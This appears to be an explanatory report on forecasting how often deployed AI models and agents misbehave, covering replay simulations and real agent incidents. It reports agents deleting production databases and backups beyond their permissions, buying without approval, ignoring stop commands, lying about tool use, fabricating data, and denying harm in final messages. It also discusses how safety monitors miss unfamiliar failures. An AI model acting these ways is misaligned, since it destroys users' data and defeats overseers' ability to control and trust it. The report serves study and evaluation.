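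Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model produced any unsafe output on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The gap is smaller than with extremism included, and ten cases are too few to measure it precisely. The extremism result also shows that a test can stop being informative once models pass it perfectly, even if the problem persists in use.

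The simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. OpenAI estimates that errors in the tail are roughly tenfold, although the worst for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
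|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI could have learned from the simulation that lying about tools was about to triple. But the simulation predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, would almost disappear. Instead, it became about three times as common.

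A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Forecasts based on this assumption were hard to improve on. The next table compares the simulation with both alternatives at each stage of the GPT-5.4 study. A p-value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it and the alternative were equally good.

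| Version of the forecasts | Better than the previous rate | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The revision in April made the simulation more realistic, but GPT-5.4 was already in use by then. The forecasts OpenAI registered before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Two later corrections fixed mistakes in the figures for the alternatives, and both made the simulation look worse by comparison. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the difficult prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

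The researchers point out that the simulation beat the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes do matter most, as they argue, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. Trusting the simulation only when it predicts a large change wouldn't solve this, because its worst forecast was of a sixfold fall in calculator hacking. A large predicted change is still a good reason to investigate further, perhaps by reading the flagged replies.

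### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own recent conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation, for example because the software differed or the tools returned different results. Most of the largest errors had this cause. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. OpenAI says it has since fixed a mismatch between its sampling software and the software that serves real users.

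The rest of the error came from using conversations with the old model in place of conversations with the new one. The successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar, so the study can't show how well the method would work after a large jump in capability, when people might start to use the model for different things. For the typical behaviour, rates also varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

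### What the comparison with real traffic leaves out

The same judge labels the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half of what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its judge's labels. OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions in earlier work, but having people label a new sample of simulated and real replies would show whether the true rates also agree. For some kinds of deception, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, and would miss more cases if models wrote down less of it.

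OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

New kinds of failure need to be more common still, because an audit may overlook one that appears only once or twice. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such behaviours. The audit found nothing new in about 700,000 conversations, so under these assumptions they could rule out new misbehaviour at rates above roughly 0.003%, or $20/n$ instead of $3/n$. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is the only new misbehaviour the researchers know of in the period, and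 it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer ones.

The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and an evaluator tests 5,000 of those and 5,000 ordinary ones. If the agent fails in 2% of the risky ones and none of the others, the risky conversations contribute $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02\%$ to the overall rate. But the ordinary ones could contribute up to $0.99 \times 3/5000$, or about 0.06%. Concentrating on risky cases improves the estimate only if the evaluator has good reason to think the rest are safe.

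The main study also covers chat, not long agent runs. It excluded Codex, business accounts, developers' use of the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files. The new model wrote only one reply per conversation, so the study couldn't measure how a user's reaction to one mistake might lead to another. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

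### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step the agent takes depends on what its tools return. The files, servers and websites from the original run may have changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the evaluators want to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this method on about 120,000 runs in which its employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. In the test, GPT-5.5 redid the final part of each run.

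The tool simulator can look up the original run, so that the same command gets the same result. It also has a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to some network services. To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the real and simulated continuations of a run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

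Fooling a judge shows that the simulated responses are plausible, but they can still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a file was deleted when a real server would have refused, the run may look convincing but end differently from a real one. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known failure rates. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs in simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

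In the simulation for GPT-5.5's system card, the new model misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways such as acting when the user had only asked a question. The second-highest level of severity occurred in 0.01% of runs for both models, and the highest never occurred. The true rate of the most severe failures could still be above zero, and its upper limit depends on the number of runs and the monitor's accuracy. With 120,000 runs, the number in the research paper, and a perfect monitor, the limit would be 0.0025%. But when OpenAI imitated an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave fewer than half of the serious cases the right severity. At that accuracy, the limit for unfamiliar failures would be more than twice as high.

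Williams and colleagues publish forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but don't compare them with its behaviour after deployment, so the evidence that such forecasts are accurate is weaker for agents than for chat. OpenAI continues to compare new agents with old ones. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks. A comparison like this can be right even if the absolute rates are wrong, provided the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

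### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only developers have recent private conversations with their models, so OpenAI tested whether outsiders could forecast failure rates from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in half of them.

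In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones but too imprecise for most decisions about whether a model is safe to release. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and few resemble an agent's job.

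Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deceptive behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for presenting uncertain information as certain.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a GPT-5.4 judge flagged answers it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, the ranking based on these flags almost matched the Petri ranking, with a correlation of 0.973. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal a general tendency that also appears in Petri's more serious scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals. If so, neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and dangerous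 behaviour. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models because it is one itself, although switching to a different OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

### A comparable validation for long-running agents

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of forecasts and real failure rates for agents that work for hours. It would need a representative sample of whole jobs, including the files, permissions and stored memory the agent started with. For the airline agent, the company could take last month's requests and restore a copy of the reservations database as it was before each one. The customers' recorded replies would soon be of little use, because they answered the old agent's questions. The company would need to simulate customers and check that they lie, plead and give up about as often as real ones.

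The company would first run the current agent in this simulation and check whether it fails as often as it does in real use. If it doesn't, a forecast for a new agent isn't much use. Next, the company would settle its definitions of failure and severity and register a forecast with an interval for each. After the release, people who don't know which runs are simulated would label a sample of simulated and real runs, including some that the automatic judge had passed. The forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming the new agent will fail as often as the old one, which OpenAI's simulation didn't achieve overall.

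The real runs need equally good records. Pan and colleagues recommend logging the exact configuration, the tools the agent used, the permissions it had, any human intervention, the effects on outside systems, and how much work the agent did.

Such a study would need about 235,000 independent runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that serious failures had doubled from one to two in 10,000 runs. Few companies could afford that many simulated jobs of several hours each. Companies could instead forecast more common warning signs, such as attempts to use a forbidden tool, but they would have to show that these signs predict real damage.

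## Evidence from agents in use

Checking a forecast requires records of what agents do after release, which outsiders can rarely read. Outsiders learn about failures mostly from news stories, users' complaints and companies' own accounts. These reports can show whether the tests cover the failures that occur in practice, but not how often they occur.

### Four failures in ordinary use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent deleted the production database, which held the live records, and made up data. It then told Lemkin that the deletion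 couldn't be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverts database changes, and Lemkin later found that the rollback worked.

Compliance and the severity of violations are the measures that fit this failure. ST-WebAgentBench had measured rule-breaking since 2024, but in business web applications rather than on code connected to a live database. Lemkin had been using the agent for at least six days, while a benchmark run usually starts from a fresh copy of the test environment and ends within hours. The biggest difference was that the agent did its development work on the same database as the live site, so a command that would have been harmless in a test destroyed real records.

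In February 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator bought eggs without its user's approval. A Washington Post columnist describes in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) how he asked it to find cheap eggs nearby. In under ten minutes, it had ordered a dozen for delivery and charged $31.43 to his credit card. OpenAI's launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, had said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

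OpenAI had tested for this kind of failure. Its system card for Operator reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that called for it. At that rate, an agent that takes twelve actions that call for confirmation has about a 63% chance of skipping at least one. The unapproved purchase was therefore consistent with the test result, which did not establish whether 92% is good enough for an agent that can spend a customer's money.

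On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad powers over the company's cloud storage. With one call, it deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. Railway, the cloud provider, didn't ask for confirmation. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and that some rental firms then couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

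A compliance test might not have settled whether the agent broke a rule. Its instructions forbade destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. They apparently didn't mention storage volumes, although the agent later wrote, in a message quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), that deleting one was far worse. A better measure is how often an agent takes destructive steps outside its task. Tests of this for coding agents were only just appearing, and one, Overeager-Gen, came out the following month. The result would also depend on the permissions the testers gave the agent. With a properly limited token, the same decision would have caused at worst an error message.

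The length of the run mattered more in another case from 2026, when a director of alignment at Meta let OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, work on her inbox. She had told it only to suggest deletions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its history to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated stop commands from her phone had no effect, and she had to end the process on her computer. A suitable test would check whether an agent still follows an instruction after condensing its history, and whether it stops when told to. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found no systematic coverage of failures caused by condensed histories.

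### Ordinary hazards and the attacks that benchmarks test

None of these four failures involved an attacker, and neither did most reported harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues classified 199 incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that did harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. The second most common was taking a high-impact step without a confirmation or limit that a human process would require. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on commercial products.

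*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) directly compares incidents with one benchmark. Its 487 records include 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark, involve an attacker. Its designers set out to test injection, so this is not a fault in the benchmark, but a company that relied on it alone would learn nothing about failures like those at Replit and PocketOS. Kumar, HN and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

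Other benchmarks, including ST-WebAgentBench and ToolEmu, do test ordinary mistakes. According to the survey of 40 benchmarks, most categories of risk now have at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. The remaining gaps are narrower. For instance, no benchmark in the survey is primarily designed to test how errors build up over a plan with many steps.

Incident reports probably also understate attacks, because a user whose agent sent a file to a stranger may never find out, while one whose database disappears will notice. Developers have worked on defences against prompt injection for years, so successful injections may be rare partly because developers tested for them. The incidents are a good reason to add ordinary hazards to the tests, but not to remove attacks from them.

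Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents, point to a gap in safety benchmarks that new tasks alone wouldn't close. The benchmarks fix the user's role and score the model's behaviour, but whether a person can see, stop or undo a failure depends on how the company has set up the agent. The researchers suggest testing the same model on the same task with different setups. For example, if Operator had only been able to report what it found, it would have responded to the request for cheap eggs with a list.

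### Rebuilding incidents as experiments

After a failure, it is easy to name a cause and a test that would have caught it. To check the causes given in reports, Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Most come in matched versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and one without it. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)],$$

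where $h$ is the harm, $H$ is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in or takes it out.

In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration application during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. Another version removes this hazard by using a temporary database for the tests. Agents built on five current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it.

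Across all the replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm. As with other tests built from difficult cases, the results don't show how often agents cause harm in use.

The paper also reports that 89% of replications reproduced the harm, but the five current models caused harm in only 57 of the 108 (53%). The rest of the 89% are replications that worked only with older or weaker models, or only after the researchers revised the replications. Some incident reports leave out so much that a replication may work for a reason unrelated to the original incident. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without access to the first versions, the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident recurred in only six cases.

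Repeating a rule did little to prevent harm, which fits Lemkin's experience. On the replications that each model had failed most often, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's message restated the rule. The researchers also added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would wipe the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, but other models still did in up to 62%.

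Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. Five models are too few to conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. But a company would probably learn more by testing an agent with its own permissions and data than by comparing models on a safety leaderboard.

### Why incident counts are not rates

If agents complete $N$ runs, a share $p$ of them cause harm, and a share $d$ of the harmful runs become public, the expected number of published incidents is

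$$I = N\,p\,d.$$

A catalogue of incidents gives only $I$. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, so the average number per month rose about sevenfold. If people also ran agents seven times as often, the failure rate may not have changed. It may even have fallen if journalists also became more interested in such stories.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. The largest catalogue below is almost 16 times the size of the smallest. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the smallest because it covers only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

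| Catalogue | Incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 | Agents that acted against the user's intention, in real use or in tests not designed to provoke this |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 199 | Harmful actions that an agent chose, including demonstrated attacks and developers' tests |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Events since 2022, including security flaws that harmed nobody |
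| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | Failures since 2016 that affected people, including chatbots and driver assistance |

The share of incidents that become public varies between companies. In METR's catalogue, 21 of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents look worse in this count mainly because Anthropic published more. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

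Databases also miss many incidents that did become public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two large databases. One had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both. If the databases had collected these incidents independently, the total would be about $20 \times 16 / 6 \approx 53$, of which they had 30 between them. The true total is probably higher, because both databases rely on the press and tend to include the same well-known stories.

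Comparisons within a catalogue can mislead too. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's actions involved real harm, compared with 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. But almost all the records with approval steps come from security researchers who reported a flaw before it hurt anyone, while many of the records on autonomous agents come from failures in use, so the difference mostly reflects how the incidents came to light. The catalogue also can't show how well safeguards work, because people seldom report a failure that a safeguard prevented, and in 390 of the 487 records it is unclear what happened with the safeguards.

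Reports are often wrong or incomplete about causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. In two cases the sources contradicted the story. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor. Its AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says the deletion caused permanent data loss, although the rollback succeeded. Accounts of the PocketOS incident also conflict. Techzine says the company couldn't fully recover several months of data, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says it recovered the data after two days.

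The agent's own explanation is rarely conclusive. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

A test looks better in hindsight than it would have beforehand. A rule that the agent must ask before every purchase or deletion would have prevented most of the failures described here, but nobody counts the useful work it would have delayed. In the replications, no harm occurred when a simulated user had to confirm the agent's actions, but GPT-5.6-luna then completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much confirmation reduced completion. Anyone proposing a test should report how often it flags agents that go on to do no harm.

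### Usage records as a denominator

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. Of the tool calls made through that interface, 80% had some kind of safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

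A small share of irreversible calls can affect many runs. If an agent makes 50 calls per run and the 0.8% that are irreversible are spread evenly, about a third of runs include at least one ($1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$). In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share. The percentages also don't show how many irreversible calls had no human in the loop. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, such calls would make up about 0.2% of all calls, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

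Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Most benchmarks include no user who could interrupt the agent, so they may overstate the harm an agent does under an attentive user and understate how much useful work it gets done.

These records come from one company, and Claude itself rated the risk and autonomy of each tool call. A single call often doesn't show how much harm it could do. At PocketOS, the agent guessed that its call would affect only the staging environment, so a model reading that call alone could have rated it low-risk. Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't show how harmful it is. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most do no damage, while the deletion at Replit did a good deal of damage even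 though a rollback could reverse it.

The study provides part of the denominator for a failure rate, but it doesn't count failures. To calculate the rate, a developer would need both numbers from the same system over the same period. For instance, it could have people check a random sample of irreversible actions and report the share that the user hadn't wanted. This would miss harm from reversible actions, but it would be a better measure of risk than the number of news stories.

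### Live trials

Researchers can also give an agent an open-ended task in the real world, with real customers or money, and study what it does. Chen and colleagues call such trials open-world evaluations and want evaluators to experiment with them, because it is hard to recreate in a benchmark the changing conditions in which people use agents. Tabassi and colleagues recommend pilots and monitored trials with real users.

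In late 2025, Anthropic had a Claude agent run a vending business in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. The agent was supposed to make a profit by choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers through the office's chat system, while people filled the machine. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that over three weeks, customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving goods away. It set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. According to the newspaper, Anthropic also added a second agent as a supervisor, but the staff used forged company documents to get free goods again.

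The airline test would probably miss this failure, because it restores the database and starts a new conversation for every customer. In the newsroom, customers could learn from one another what worked, and one concession could lead to the next. Anyone who reads the full record can trace that process, which is the main advantage of a live trial over a score.

A single trial like this gives little information about failure rates. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, one bankruptcy in one trial is compatible at the 95% level with any failure rate above 5%. Three successful trials in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The customers were also atypical, since journalists testing an AI shopkeeper have more reason to trick it than ordinary customers do. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how a human shopkeeper would have done with the same customers.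 METR's randomised trials with software developers did include a comparison, but they measured working time rather than how agents fail.

Live trials are more useful for suggesting what a larger test should include. For example, an evaluator could simulate the newsroom trial, with several customers who share what they learn over a few weeks, and run the simulation many times with different models. If the agents never gave away their stock, that would suggest the simulated customers were too easy to refuse.

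### What developers disclose and have to report

The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 widely used agents, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no public information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have run tests they didn't disclose, but customers can't judge how well those tests matched their own use.

Incident reports also omit information that evaluators need. Among the replications in which current models didn't reproduce the incident at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the product displays images in the agent's replies. Reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or the tool output just before the harmful step. The two repositories that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used don't record how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input,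 or whether anyone could undo the result.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers of the most capable models to evaluate them rigorously. The evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so a developer should be able to explain why a result is evidence of behaviour outside the test. The scaffolds and tools used must also match the expected use. An evaluation of a coding agent for small companies would then have to consider poorly restricted access tokens like the one at PocketOS, although the Code isn't that specific.

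The AI Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Fortune (2026). The Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An unwanted purchase of eggs clearly falls below the threshold for a serious incident, and the loss of a small company's database may too. Even if every developer complied, the reports would therefore omit many ordinary failures that evaluators could learn from.

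The reports also don't automatically become public. In September 2026, according to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission wouldn't say when it had received the report, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.
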